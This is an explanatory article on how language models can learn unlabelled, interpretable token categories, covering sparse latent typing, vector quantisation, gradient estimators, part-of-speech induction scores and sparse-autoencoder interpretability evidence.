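# Learning interpretable token categories without labels in language models, and how far they can be checked

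## How a model can sort tokens into categories without labels

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict words. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, and people can learn very little from those numbers directly. Some researchers therefore train models that also assign each word to one of a limited number of categories, which they hope will be easier to interpret. The categories form while the model learns to predict or reconstruct text, without anyone defining them beforehand or labelling the words. People then have to work out what, if anything, the categories mean.

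### Tokens, hidden states and latent types

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, punctuation marks, or pieces of rarer words. The model turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector using the tokens around it, so the vector for "star" differs between a sentence about telescopes and one about Hollywood. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The base version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each hidden state holds 768 numbers.

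Language models do most of their learning in pre-training, a long first phase on unlabelled text. In next-word prediction, the model is given text such as "Australian scientist discovers" and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, and training raises it for the sentences in the training text. In masked-word prediction, which BERT uses, the training program hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Neither task requires the model to sort tokens into categories, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language Model Pre-Training with Sparse Latent Typing* that a model can become good at recovering missing words without forming any representation that a person could interpret.

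A model can sort tokens into categories by using a latent variable, a quantity that the model assumes but nobody observes. Here, the latent variable is each token's category, which has to be inferred from the text. Suppose there are two equally common categories, and "telescope" makes up 2% of the tokens in category 1 and 0.1% of those in category 2. By Bayes' rule, a given "telescope" has about a 95% probability of belonging to category 1. A latent variable can also be continuous, a vector instead of a category. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that a discrete variable sorts the data into clusters, while a continuous one compresses it into fewer dimensions. When a model assigns each token to one of a fixed number of unlabelled clusters, the clusters are called latent types.

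The case for discrete types is mostly practical. Anyone can print the tokens assigned to type 12 and try to name the type, though the tokens may have nothing in common. A continuous vector offers no such list, and, as Levy and Goldberg observed in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2014), its individual dimensions are hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues go further and take it as a premise that a representation must be discrete to be interpretable.

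### There is more than one sensible way to sort words

Levy and Goldberg use the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope" as an example. Here are two ways of typing its words:

| Word | By grammar | By topic |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | adjective | places |
| scientist | noun | science |
| discovers | verb | science |
| star | noun | science |
| with | preposition | none |
| telescope | noun | science |

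Both columns are valid, and a model's training affects which one it tends towards. *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, 2004) contrasted two older kinds of statistical model. A hidden Markov model, in which each word's category depends on the category just before it, picks up short-range patterns and groups nouns together whatever they are about. A topic model picks up which words appear in the same documents, and it assigns even "the" to a topic, although the word has no subject matter. The paper combined the two models, so that one part handled the grammatical words and the other sorted the content words by subject.

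The result still depended on the training text. When the joint model was trained on 1,713 machine-learning papers, it put "model", "algorithm" and "network" among the grammatical words. Those words appear in nearly every such paper, so they don't help distinguish one paper's subject from another's.

Levy and Goldberg ran a cleaner comparison, because they kept the learning method and the text (English Wikipedia) fixed and changed only what counted as a word's context. With the five words on either side as context, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" included "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "Snape". With grammatically linked words as context, they were other schools, such as "Sunnydale" and "Greendale". "Florida" likewise went from sitting near Tampa and Jacksonville to sitting near Texas and California. These were continuous vectors and not types, but any types cut from them would inherit the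 difference. So when a model produces types that look like parts of speech, or like topics, some of the credit belongs to the people who chose the objective and the text. (Whether text could settle the categories even in principle is the question of identifiability.)

### What the losses reward, and how they fail

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Methods for learning types usually combine several losses, because a model can easily reduce any one of them without learning useful types.

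A reconstruction loss penalises the model for failing to recover the original text, or the original hidden state, from its compressed form. This rewards keeping information, but does not by itself reward discarding any. With as many types as there are words, every word could have its own type, and the types would merely relabel the vocabulary. The model may also make little use of the types. In sparse latent typing, the method of Ren and colleagues, the decoder rebuilds the sentence from the hidden states of the selected tokens along with their types, so it could in principle do well without learning much from the types.

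A sparsity loss penalises the use of many types, tokens or features at once, so it is lowest when the model uses none. Ren and colleagues showed this happening by raising the weight on their sparsity loss, which rewards the model for giving tokens the zero type, a special type that hides a token from the decoder. Their test sentence was about a woman murdered in her New York office just after learning that *Waitress* had got into the Sundance Film Festival. At a weight of 0.05, the model kept 14 tokens and the decoder rebuilt the sentence almost perfectly. At 0.06, it kept five, and the rebuilt sentence placed the murder in the Philippines. At 0.07, it kept none, and the decoder produced "the u. s. officials have been critical of the country's", which is plausible as news text but unrelated to the input.

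A diversity loss penalises a model for using a few types much more often than the rest. It guards against assigning every token the same type, but assigning types uniformly at random would also satisfy it perfectly.

Ren and colleagues also trained versions with some of the losses switched off, and scored each on recognising new kinds of names from one or two examples. Ordinary masked-word training scored 46.10. Adding only the sparsity loss gave 45.72, adding only the diversity loss gave 45.87, and adding all three gave 47.20. These results fit the argument, but the gaps are small, and the test measures how useful the hidden states are for finding names, which types could help with even if people couldn't read them.

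The worst failures are called collapse, in which the model gives nearly all tokens the same type or ignores the types altogether. Ignoring the types is a greater risk when the decoder is strong. If the decoder can already predict each word well from the words before it, the types can improve its predictions very little, so training does little to make them informative.

### Training through a choice

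Choosing a type also causes a technical problem, because neural networks learn from gradients. For each adjustable number in the network, the gradient measures how the loss would change if that number moved slightly. This works when small movements have small effects, which is not the case for a choice among categories.

Vector quantisation shows the difficulty clearly. The model keeps a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes, and replaces each hidden state with the nearest code. Take a hidden state of (0.9, 0.3) and a codebook of three codes, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The squared distances are:

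- to A: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.10
- to B: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 1.30
- to C: (0.9 + 1)² + (0.3 + 1)² = 5.30

A is nearest, so the token's type is A, and the rest of the network receives (1, 0) in place of (0.9, 0.3).

If the hidden state moves slightly, to (0.91, 0.3), A is still nearest, the decoder still receives (1, 0), and the loss does not change, so the gradient is zero. If the hidden state moves far enough toward B, the choice switches abruptly to B. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, describe the same problem for units that output only 0 or 1. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no useful signal reaches the earlier layers.

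One remedy is the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass, the network makes the hard choice as usual. On the backward pass, the training program copies the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the hidden state, almost as if no choice had been made. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) trained their quantised model, the VQ-VAE, this way in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*.

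In the example, a gradient of (2, −2) at (1, 0) would mean that the loss falls if the first number goes down and the second goes up. Copying this gradient to the hidden state and taking a step of size 0.2 against it moves the hidden state from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.7). Strictly, the step changes the network's weights, and the hidden state moves as a result. The squared distance is now 0.74 to A and 0.34 to B, so the token changes type. The model has learned to make a different choice, although the true gradient of the choice was zero.

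The straight-through gradient is somewhat inaccurate because the program measured it at (1, 0) but applied it at (0.9, 0.3). Errors of this kind are why *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), which looks for better estimators, classes the straight-through estimator as biased. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* that the error is at most the distance between the hidden state and its code, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the loss curves. Training is therefore steadier when the codes are close to the hidden states.

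Copying the gradient past the codebook also prevents the reconstruction loss from updating the codes. Van den Oord and colleagues add one term that pulls the selected code towards the hidden state, and another, the commitment loss, that keeps the hidden state near its code. Neither term updates a code that has no tokens assigned to it, so that code may stay unused for the rest of training. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes this effect, called codebook collapse, as a longstanding problem that can be worse in large codebooks.

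The usage rate, the share of codes that are used at all, doesn't measure how evenly tokens are spread across the codes. If four codes take 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the tokens, the usage rate is still 100%. Fang and colleagues therefore also report perplexity, roughly the number of codes in effective use, which is about 1.2 in this example. A high usage rate doesn't make the codes accurate either. In one of Fang and colleagues' simulations, a codebook with 93.3% of its codes in use had five times the error of another with 61.3% in use.

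### What "interpretable" can mean

If the types have not collapsed, researchers who call them interpretable may mean that people can name the types, that the types match an existing set of labels, or that the model's output depends on a type in the way its name implies. These claims need different evidence, because one can be true of a set of types when another is false.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's final hidden states into 1,000 clusters. Annotators examined 279 of them and judged 243 (87.1%) to be meaningful. The standard was generous, since any shared spelling, grammar or meaning counted. The researchers then compared all 1,000 clusters with standard part-of-speech tags, counting a match when 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. Only 30% matched, rising to 50% when they merged the tags into nine broad ones. The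 clusters often followed distinctions that the tags ignore, such as the one between land, sea and air animals, so a poor match with a label set may just mean that the model sorts words by something else.

Researchers often report the match as one score for a whole set of types, and that score can be respectable even if nobody can describe some of the types.

Testing whether the output causally depends on a type requires changing the type inside the running model and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's hidden states as sums of a few learned features, usually after the model has been trained. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary". Anyone reading the examples that activate it would name it after that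 word. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The name "primary" described what activated the feature but was a poor guide to its effect on the output. They found that features that track the input closely are rarely the ones that change the output predictably. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what a feature reads and what it writes, either of which may be interpretable without the other.

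Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders and scored each on how well a language model could describe its features and how well those features steered a model's output. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that for two autoencoders picked at random, the more describable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation disappeared among the features with the strongest effects.

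Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and found that removing it seldom changed the output in one consistent direction. A single successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that a feature's name is correct. Autoencoder features vary in strength and several are active at once, so these results don't carry over directly to types, but there is no obvious reason types would avoid the same problem.

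### Built in or extracted

Dalvi and colleagues extracted their clusters from a finished model, BERT, and the clusters played no part in computing its output. Other categories are trained as part of the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two kinds by whether the interpretable parts lie on the computation path, so that modifying them directly changes the output. A codebook inside the network meets this criterion because later layers receive the code in place of the original hidden state. A sparse autoencoder does not meet it, although researchers can insert one into a finished model in order to intervene. The autoencoder reproduces the hidden states only approximately, and inserting it disturbs what the researchers are trying to measure.

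A type on the path from the text to the model's output can affect that output, but not necessarily in the way its name implies, and it may have very little effect if other information bypasses the types. In sparse latent typing, the model learns its types during training, and the decoder uses them to rebuild sentences. For later tasks, such as finding names or events in a news story, Ren and colleagues keep only the text encoder, the part that computes the hidden states. The types helped shape that encoder, but they are no longer a step in computing the answer.

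## Part-of-speech induction, where an answer key exists

Researchers were sorting words into unlabelled categories long before sparse latent typing. In the oldest version of the task, part-of-speech induction, a program reads raw text and gives every word one of m tags. The tags are only numbers, and the program starts with no information about parts of speech. Linguists have already tagged some of the same text by hand, so researchers can compare the program's tags with the linguists'. Most newer methods for learning types have no such answer key.

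The usual answer key for English is the Penn Treebank, about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text labeled with 45 tags. The tags are finer than the parts of speech in school grammar. For instance, singular and plural nouns have separate tags, and verbs have six. For other languages, researchers often use the universal treebank, which covers ten languages with a coarser set of 12 tags.

### Marking the answers

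The program's tags have no names, so someone has to decide how they correspond to the linguists' tags. The most common score, many-to-one accuracy, is the share of words tagged correctly after each cluster (all the words with the same induced tag) is renamed after the linguists' tag that is most common in it. Several clusters may get the same name.

V-measure compares clusters with the true tags without first renaming each cluster as a tag. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) builds the score from homogeneity, which is high when each cluster contains only one true tag, and completeness, which is high when each true tag falls into only one cluster.

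Suppose a program sorts 16 words into three clusters:

| | Noun | Verb | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Clusters 1 and 2 both become "noun". Cluster 3 is a tie, so we label it "verb". Twelve of the 16 words then have the right label, so many-to-one accuracy is 75%.

V-measure uses entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Half the words are nouns and a quarter each are verbs and adjectives, so the entropy of the true tags is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Knowing a word's cluster removes all the uncertainty for eight words and leaves one bit (verb or adjective?) for the other eight, an average of 0.5 bits. In the other direction, the entropy of the clusters is also 1.5 bits, and knowing the true tag leaves one bit (cluster 1 or 2?) for the eight nouns, again an average of 0.5. So:

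- homogeneity = 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67
- completeness = 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67
- V-measure, the harmonic mean of the two, = 0.67

If each of the 16 words has its own cluster, every cluster is labeled with the tag of its only member, so many-to-one accuracy is 100% even though the program has not grouped any words. Homogeneity is also perfect, but completeness falls to 0.375, which lowers V-measure to 0.55.

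Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, ran the same check on the whole Penn Treebank. One cluster per word scored 100% on many-to-one accuracy and 35.42 out of 100 on V-measure. Putting all the words in a single cluster, as collapse would, scored 13.97% and 0. Less extreme cluster counts also affect the score. With one of the older methods, many-to-one accuracy rose to almost 85% when they allowed 200 clusters.

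For this reason, researchers usually fix m at the number of true tags, 45 for the Penn Treebank and 12 for the universal treebank. This makes the scores comparable, but it gives the program a fact from the answer key that raw text would not have supplied.

### From word pairs to neural networks

Brown clustering, which dates from 1992, puts each distinct word into one of m classes, using only pairs of neighbouring words. It looks for the classes that make the class of one word as informative as possible about the class of the next. The measure is mutual information, which is the sum, over all pairs of classes c and c′, of

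p(c, c′) × log [ p(c, c′) / (p(c) × p(c′)) ]

where p(c, c′) is how often a word of class c comes just before a word of class c′. A class containing "the" and "a" does well, because the next word is so often a noun or an adjective. If every word is in one class, the mutual information is zero, the lowest it can be, so the objective gives no reward for collapse. Trying every possible sorting would take far too long. The program therefore starts with the most frequent words in classes of their own, and repeatedly merges whichever two classes lose the least information.

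Brown clustering, a simple method, was the oldest of the seven systems that Christodoulopoulos and colleagues compared. It ran in about ten minutes and beat three newer systems that took between four and ten hours.

A hidden Markov tagger works from a model of how the text arose. Each tag depends on the tag before it, and each word depends on its own tag. The probability of a sentence together with a sequence of tags is the product, over all positions i, of

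p(tag i | tag i−1) × p(word i | tag i)

Training adjusts both sets of probabilities to make the text as likely as possible, summing over all the tag sequences that could have produced it. Unlike Brown clustering, this model allows "increase" to be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

Making text likely is a different goal from finding parts of speech. Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, found that hidden Markov models trained with EM give each tag roughly the same number of words. The true tags have very uneven frequencies, and six of them cover more than 55% of the Penn Treebank, so the models probably split the common categories across several tags. Johnson also remarked that linguists do not use likelihood as a test for identifying grammatical structure.

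Hidden Markov taggers also tend to use too many tags for the same word. One fix is to assume that each distinct word has only one tag. Dubbin and Blunsom (2014), in *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction*, call this assumption obviously incorrect, but in their comparison it raised the many-to-one accuracy of one such tagger from 70.2% to 75.6%. Most words take the same tag nearly every time they appear, so the assumption rules out many wrong tags and few correct ones.

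*Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models* (Tran, Bisk and colleagues, 2016) replaced the two tables of probabilities with small neural networks. This alone changed accuracy little (59.8%, against 62.5% for the ordinary version), since the objective and the available information were the same. Accuracy reached 79.1% with the addition of a network that reads a word's letters, and so can pick up endings like "-ing", and another that reads all the preceding words.

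### Tags that the context can predict

Stratos (2018), in *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, went back to the idea behind Brown clustering and adapted it to neural networks. The method uses two of them. One network receives only the word and its spelling, and outputs a probability q for each tag. The other receives only the two words on either side, and outputs a probability p for each tag. In "had these keys in my", the ending of "keys" suggests a plural noun, and so does "these" just before it. Training rewards the networks for agreeing, and the quantity to maximise is

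J = H(Z) − H(q, p)

H(q, p) is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the context network predicts the word network's tag. It is zero when the prediction is always certain and correct. H(Z) is the entropy of the tags over the whole text and is highest when the model uses all of them equally often.

Without H(Z), the networks could agree perfectly by giving tag 1 to everything. With it, J for that solution is 0 − 0 = 0. If the model used all 45 tags equally and the context always predicted the right one, J would be log₂ 45 − 0, or about 5.5 bits. If the context gave no clue to the tag, the cross-entropy would be at least as large as H(Z), so J could not rise above zero however varied the tags were. The entropy term therefore acts as a diversity loss, while the cross-entropy stops the model from raising the entropy with arbitrary tags. J is never greater than the mutual information between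 the tag and its context, so training raises a lower bound on that quantity.

H(Z) depends on the whole text, but training uses small batches, and a batch of 80 words is too small to estimate how often a model uses each of 45 tags. Stratos proved that the resulting gradient error is much milder for this objective than for a direct generalisation of Brown's. The new objective trained well on batches of 80 words and averaged 78.1% on the Penn Treebank. The generalised Brown objective reached 48.8% and made no real progress without batches of about 10,000.

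The objective is only partly responsible for this. When Stratos removed the part of the network that processes spelling, the best model's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 65.6%, no better than Brown clustering. Using one or three words of context on each side, instead of two, lowered accuracy by about four points. The entropy term also favours tags of equal size, which is a drawback because the true tags vary widely in size.

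### Reconstructing masked tags

The two words on either side of a word are often not enough to determine its tag. An English verb has to agree with its subject, which may be far away. For example, "areas ... are" and "news ... is" differ in the tags of both the noun and the verb. Zhou, Zhang and Bansal (2022) tried to capture such links in *Masked Part-Of-Speech Model* by adapting BERT's masked-word training to tags.

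Their model first gives each word a tag on the basis of the word alone. The training program then hides 15% of the tags. A second network reads the remaining tags across the whole sentence, predicts each hidden tag, and predicts the word from that tag:

p(word | other tags) = sum over all tags z of p(word | z) × p(z | other tags)

Training raises the logarithm of this probability at the hidden positions. The second network receives only tags, so it can predict the missing word well only if the tags carry information about one another. Choosing a tag is a discrete step, so the gradient through it is estimated with a version of the straight-through estimator that adds random noise to the choice.

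The objective discourages collapse even though it has no entropy term. If all words had the same tag, the remaining tags would carry no information, and the network could do no better than predict words by their overall frequency.

One limit of the design is that each distinct word always gets the same tag, although "that" has three tags in the answer key. Even a perfect model of this kind could score at most 94.6% on the Penn Treebank.

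### The scores and their spread

Here are average many-to-one accuracies on the Penn Treebank using 45 clusters, with standard deviations over random starts. The figures for the neural tagger and the masked model come from Zhou, Zhang and Bansal, and the rest come from Stratos.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov tagger | 62.6 | ±1.1 |
| Brown clustering | 65.6 | no random start |
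| Neural hidden Markov tagger | 75.0 | ±1.5 |
| Masked Part-of-Speech Model | 77.9 | ±1.8 |
| Mutual-information objective | 78.1 | ±0.8 |

The last two are indistinguishable. The neural tagger's 75.0% is an average over five runs of the published code, four points below the single figure in the original paper. This tagger is very sensitive to its starting weights. When Tran and colleagues began training with all the weights very close to zero, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.5%.

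Researchers also have to decide which version of a model to report, and they may use the answer key to do it. Stratos tuned the settings for accuracy on the Penn Treebank itself. The masked model scores 77.9% when versions are chosen by training loss, without the key, and 78.6% when they are chosen by the key. In Italian, choosing by the key raises the score from 64.2% to 69.7%.

Choosing a model by its training loss avoids using the answer key, but it is not a very good way to find the most accurate tagger. In *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) compared six versions of a tagger that takes its word vectors from ELMo, a pre-trained language model. The version that assigned the text the highest likelihood was the least accurate, at 79.98%, while the most accurate, at 83.20%, ranked fifth on likelihood.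 They suspect that some earlier researchers made modelling choices by looking directly at the evaluation scores. Their final result of 83.21% was a record for unsupervised tagging at the time, but taggers trained on labelled text exceeded 97.5%.

Results in other languages vary more. With settings fixed on English, the mutual-information objective averaged 71.4% over the ten languages of the universal treebank, from 65.6% in Korean to 77.9% in Japanese, with a standard deviation as high as 3.3 points in Italian. The masked model scored higher in four of the ten languages when the answer key was used to choose the version of each model. Its lead in Spanish, 73.2% to 73.1%, is too small to be meaningful given the spread, but its lead in Brazilian Portuguese, 76.2% to 70.7%, is more convincing.

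In Korean the masked model scored only 55.2%. Zhou, Zhang and Bansal suggest this is because neighbouring tags predict each other much less well in the Korean answer key than in the English one (a mutual information of 0.27 against 0.86). Their objective rewards tags that predict one another. If the linguists' tags don't, a model can improve on the objective while its tags match the key less closely.

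### A test with only one right answer

With real text, it is hard to tell whether a model has failed or found something else. The same paper therefore includes an artificial language in which the correct tags are known by construction. It has six tags with five words each: two kinds of noun (n1 and n2), two kinds of verb (v1 and v2), and two kinds of filler. An n1 noun always goes with a v1 verb, and an n2 noun with a v2 verb. In the easy version the noun and verb are adjacent, and in the hard version two to four filler words separate them. Each version has 40,000 sentences, which should be ample.

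The researchers trained each model 20 times. The table shows average accuracy, with the share of runs that got every tag right in brackets:

| Model | Adjacent | 2–4 words apart |
|---|---|---|
| Masked model, one tag of context on each side | 99.50 (95%) | 87.19 (0%) |
| Masked model, whole sentence | 96.50 (75%) | 95.31 (30%) |
| Mutual-information objective | 92.99 (30%) | 86.56 (0%) |
| Neural hidden Markov tagger | 80.97 (0%) | 82.50 (0%) |

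None of them solved even the easy version every time, although their scores benefit from using the answer key to choose versions. The averages also make the results look better than they are. If sentences with one and two blocks of filler are equally common, a model that merges the two kinds of noun and merges the two kinds of verb still scores about 80% on the easy version, only slightly below the neural tagger's average.

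The text contained the information, and some runs of the masked model found it. The researchers therefore suspect the training process, which can get stuck on a solution such as treating n1 and n2 as one tag. Adding distinctive word endings made nearly all the models slightly worse, perhaps because the endings of n1 and n2 words shared a letter, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

The same weakness shows up in English. The Penn Treebank has a tag for present-tense verbs like "are" that don't go with a third-person singular subject. This tag occurs 15,377 times, yet it was not the most common tag in any of the masked model's clusters. The model grouped most of those verbs with base forms or with verbs like "is".

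### What agreement with linguists can show

A score of 78% is good evidence that an objective picks up grammar, since 45 random clusters score about 14%. It is much weaker evidence about any particular cluster, because a model can miss a whole grammatical category and barely lower its score. The missing verb tag, for example, covers only about 1.3% of the words.

Low scores are harder to interpret. If the program in the 16-word example separated the verbs from the adjectives but still split the nouns into two clusters, its V-measure would be 0.86 instead of 1. If one noun cluster contained people and the other contained things, the program would lose points for a sensible distinction that isn't in the answer key.

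Something similar happens with real data. When Christodoulopoulos and colleagues reduced a 17-tag version of the Penn key to 13 tags, scores fell, partly because the systems had separated kinds of punctuation that the smaller key merged. The masked model grouped "million", "billion" and "%" together, which is reasonable in a financial newspaper, whatever their official tags.

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues also tried a score that needs no answer key, based on whether words in the same cluster can fill the same gap, such as "the ___ ball". Tags from a supervised tagger, which matched the linguists' tags about 98% of the time, scored worse than Brown clusters. The researchers attribute this to meaning, which affects what can fill a gap and which unsupervised clusters tend to pick up along with grammar. This doesn't make the key wrong, but it means the 20 or so points between these models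 and a perfect score are not all mistakes. Finding out how many are mistakes requires looking at the clusters or building tests like the artificial language.

The Penn Treebank scores are now mainly of historical interest, and related work from 2026 has other aims. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) uses machine translation to transfer tags from a language that already has them, and covers 28 language pairs. The method needs no labels in the new language and no existing translations, but people still had to define the tags.

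*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026), which is closer to the original question, found that models that had to work out sentence structure themselves grouped words tightly by syntactic type, without any labels. A "student" model that received the finished structures showed little such grouping. Compressing the student's representations more heavily reduced its reconstruction quality from 0.95 to 0.86 but did not make its word groups clearer. So compression alone did not produce the categories here, and a model could parse without them.

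In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on labelled text to identify 17 parts of speech from the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. Because it used labels, the study was a search for known categories rather than induction. Classifiers using 498 of the 131,072 features reached about 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for the full set and 24% for randomly chosen features. Each part of speech needed a group of features rather than a single one, and the groups overlapped, with the features for one part of speech often active on words of another.

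They also gave each distinct word a random tag and retrained the classifier, which then reached only 54%. They conclude from this that a word's identity plays a minor role. That seems too strong, because the same kind of classifier scored 88% on the model's input vectors, which contain no information about context. Most of these tags can therefore be guessed from the word alone.

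## How sparse latent typing works

Ren and colleagues wanted a model that picks out only the keywords of a sentence and gives each one a type, whereas part-of-speech induction tags every word, including "the" and "of". They took the idea from information extraction, the task of finding facts in text, where a program typically selects the relevant words, such as a person's name, and then classifies them. Such programs usually learn both steps from labelled examples, but sparse latent typing learns them from raw text. It does this by hiding as many tokens as it can from a decoder that must still rebuild the sentence.

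### From a sentence to typed keywords

The sentence first goes through BERT, which acts as the encoder and computes a hidden state of 768 numbers for each token. A classifier then scores each hidden state against 64 types. It is about as simple as a classifier can be, because it only multiplies the hidden states by a learned table of weights:

L = XW

X has one row per token and 768 columns, W is 768 by 64, and L holds the scores. The classifier handles each token separately, but BERT has already mixed the context into each hidden state, so the same word can get different types in different sentences.

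Each type also has a vector of 768 numbers, which starts out random and changes during training. When a token gets a type, the model multiplies the token's hidden state by the type's vector, number by number. With three numbers instead of 768, a hidden state of (0.9, 0.3, −0.5) and a type vector of (1, 2, 0.4) give (0.9, 0.6, −0.2).

Unlike the other types, type 0, the zero type, has a vector of zeros that stays fixed during training. The model leaves out a token by giving it this type, because multiplying the token's hidden state by the vector produces only zeros and the decoder gets nothing from that position.

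The decoder is a single transformer layer that rebuilds the sentence from left to right. It predicts each word from the words before it and from the products of hidden states and type vectors. In training, it gets the correct preceding words. To print a reconstruction, Ren and Zhang's released code (*model.py*) replaces those words with only the marker that opens the sentence and lets the decoder continue from its own output, which makes the printed reconstructions a harder test than the training task.

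Ren and colleagues took the one-layer decoder partly from *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models* (2021). In that paper, Montero, Pappas and Smith kept a pre-trained language model fixed and trained only a bottleneck and a small decoder, which had to rebuild the sentence from the bottleneck's output. In sparse latent typing, the decoder gets a separate vector for each token the model keeps.

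### Choosing a type with Gumbel-softmax

Picking the highest-scoring type would block the gradient, for the same reason picking the nearest code does. Ren and colleagues avoid this with Gumbel-softmax, a method from Jang, Gu and Poole's *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). It replaces the hard choice with a weighted blend of all the types, and concentrates more of the weight on one type as training goes on.

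For each token and type, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes the noise g = −log(−log u). It adds the noise to the type's score, and turns the results into proportions:

P(type v) = exp((score v + g v) / τ) / sum over all types k of exp((score k + g k) / τ)

If the program took the type with the highest noisy score, it would pick each type with exactly the probability given by the original scores. The noise therefore means that the model sometimes uses less likely types. The temperature τ controls how close the blend is to a single type.

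Suppose a token scores 2, 1 and 0 on types A, B and C, which gives A a 67% chance. The program happens to draw noise of −0.48, 1.03 and 0.37, so the noisy scores are 1.52, 2.03 and 0.37, and B comes out ahead this time. The blend then depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 72% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% |

The token's type vector is the corresponding mixture of the vectors for A, B and C. The proportions change smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can flow back through the classifier to BERT.

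A very low temperature would give almost discrete choices from the beginning, but Jang and colleagues point out that the gradients then vary a lot from one sample to the next. High temperatures give steadier gradients for a choice that isn't really discrete. The usual compromise is to start high and come down. Ren and colleagues set

τ = max(5 × 0.99997^T, 0.5)

at training step T. This gives 5 at the start and about 1.1 at step 50,000. The temperature reaches its floor of 0.5 near step 76,750 and stays there.

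At a temperature of 0.5, the model can still blend types, as the table shows. After training, it stops adding noise and blending types, and uses only the type with the highest score. The decoder therefore receives slightly different inputs from those it was trained on. Lowering the temperature reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it.

A straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax makes a hard choice on the forward pass and uses the blend only for the gradient. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used it to learn discrete units of speech. The sparse latent typing code uses the soft version. Jang and colleagues' results give some support for this choice. On a model of handwritten digits with categorical variables, the soft version reached a test loss of 101.5, compared with 107.8 for the straight-through version, even though both made hard choices at test time.

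### Why the zero type makes sparsity trainable

The aim is to select as few keywords as possible, but the keyword count, like a hard choice of type, provides no useful gradient.

A token is left out when the classifier assigns it type 0, which has a probability like any other type. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for type 0, the expected number of tokens left out is 1.0. This total changes smoothly with the probabilities, so training can optimize it.

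The blending also lets a token fade out gradually. If a token's blend is 90% type 0 and 10% type 7, the decoder receives the hidden state multiplied by a tenth of type 7's vector. In principle, a vector scaled to a tenth of its size contains the same information, so the token is hidden from the decoder only when the share of type 0 gets very close to 100%, or when the model has to choose a single type after training.

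Multiplication also affects the backward pass, where the gradient that reaches a hidden state is the decoder's gradient multiplied by the same type vector. For a token of type 0 that product is zero, so the reconstruction loss does not adjust the token's hidden state through that position. For tokens that share any other type, the same vector scales all their gradients. Ren and colleagues argue that this should guide the encoder better than adding the type vector to the hidden state or appending it. Their ablations do not test this claim, because they vary the losses and not the way of combining the vectors.

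### The four losses

The total loss is a weighted sum:

total = masked-word loss + α × reconstruction loss + β × sparsity loss + γ × diversity loss

For training that starts from BERT, α = 0.05, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The four parts are:

- **Masked-word loss.** BERT's original task, with 15% of tokens hidden. It keeps the encoder working as a language model.
- **Reconstruction loss.** The negative log of the probability that the decoder assigns to the original sentence.
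- **Sparsity loss.** −log(average probability of type 0). It is 0 when every token is certain to have type 0, about 0.69 when the average is a half, and 2.3 when it is a tenth.
- **Diversity loss.** (1/64) × sum over all types v of p̄(v) log p̄(v), where p̄(v) is the average probability of type v across the tokens.

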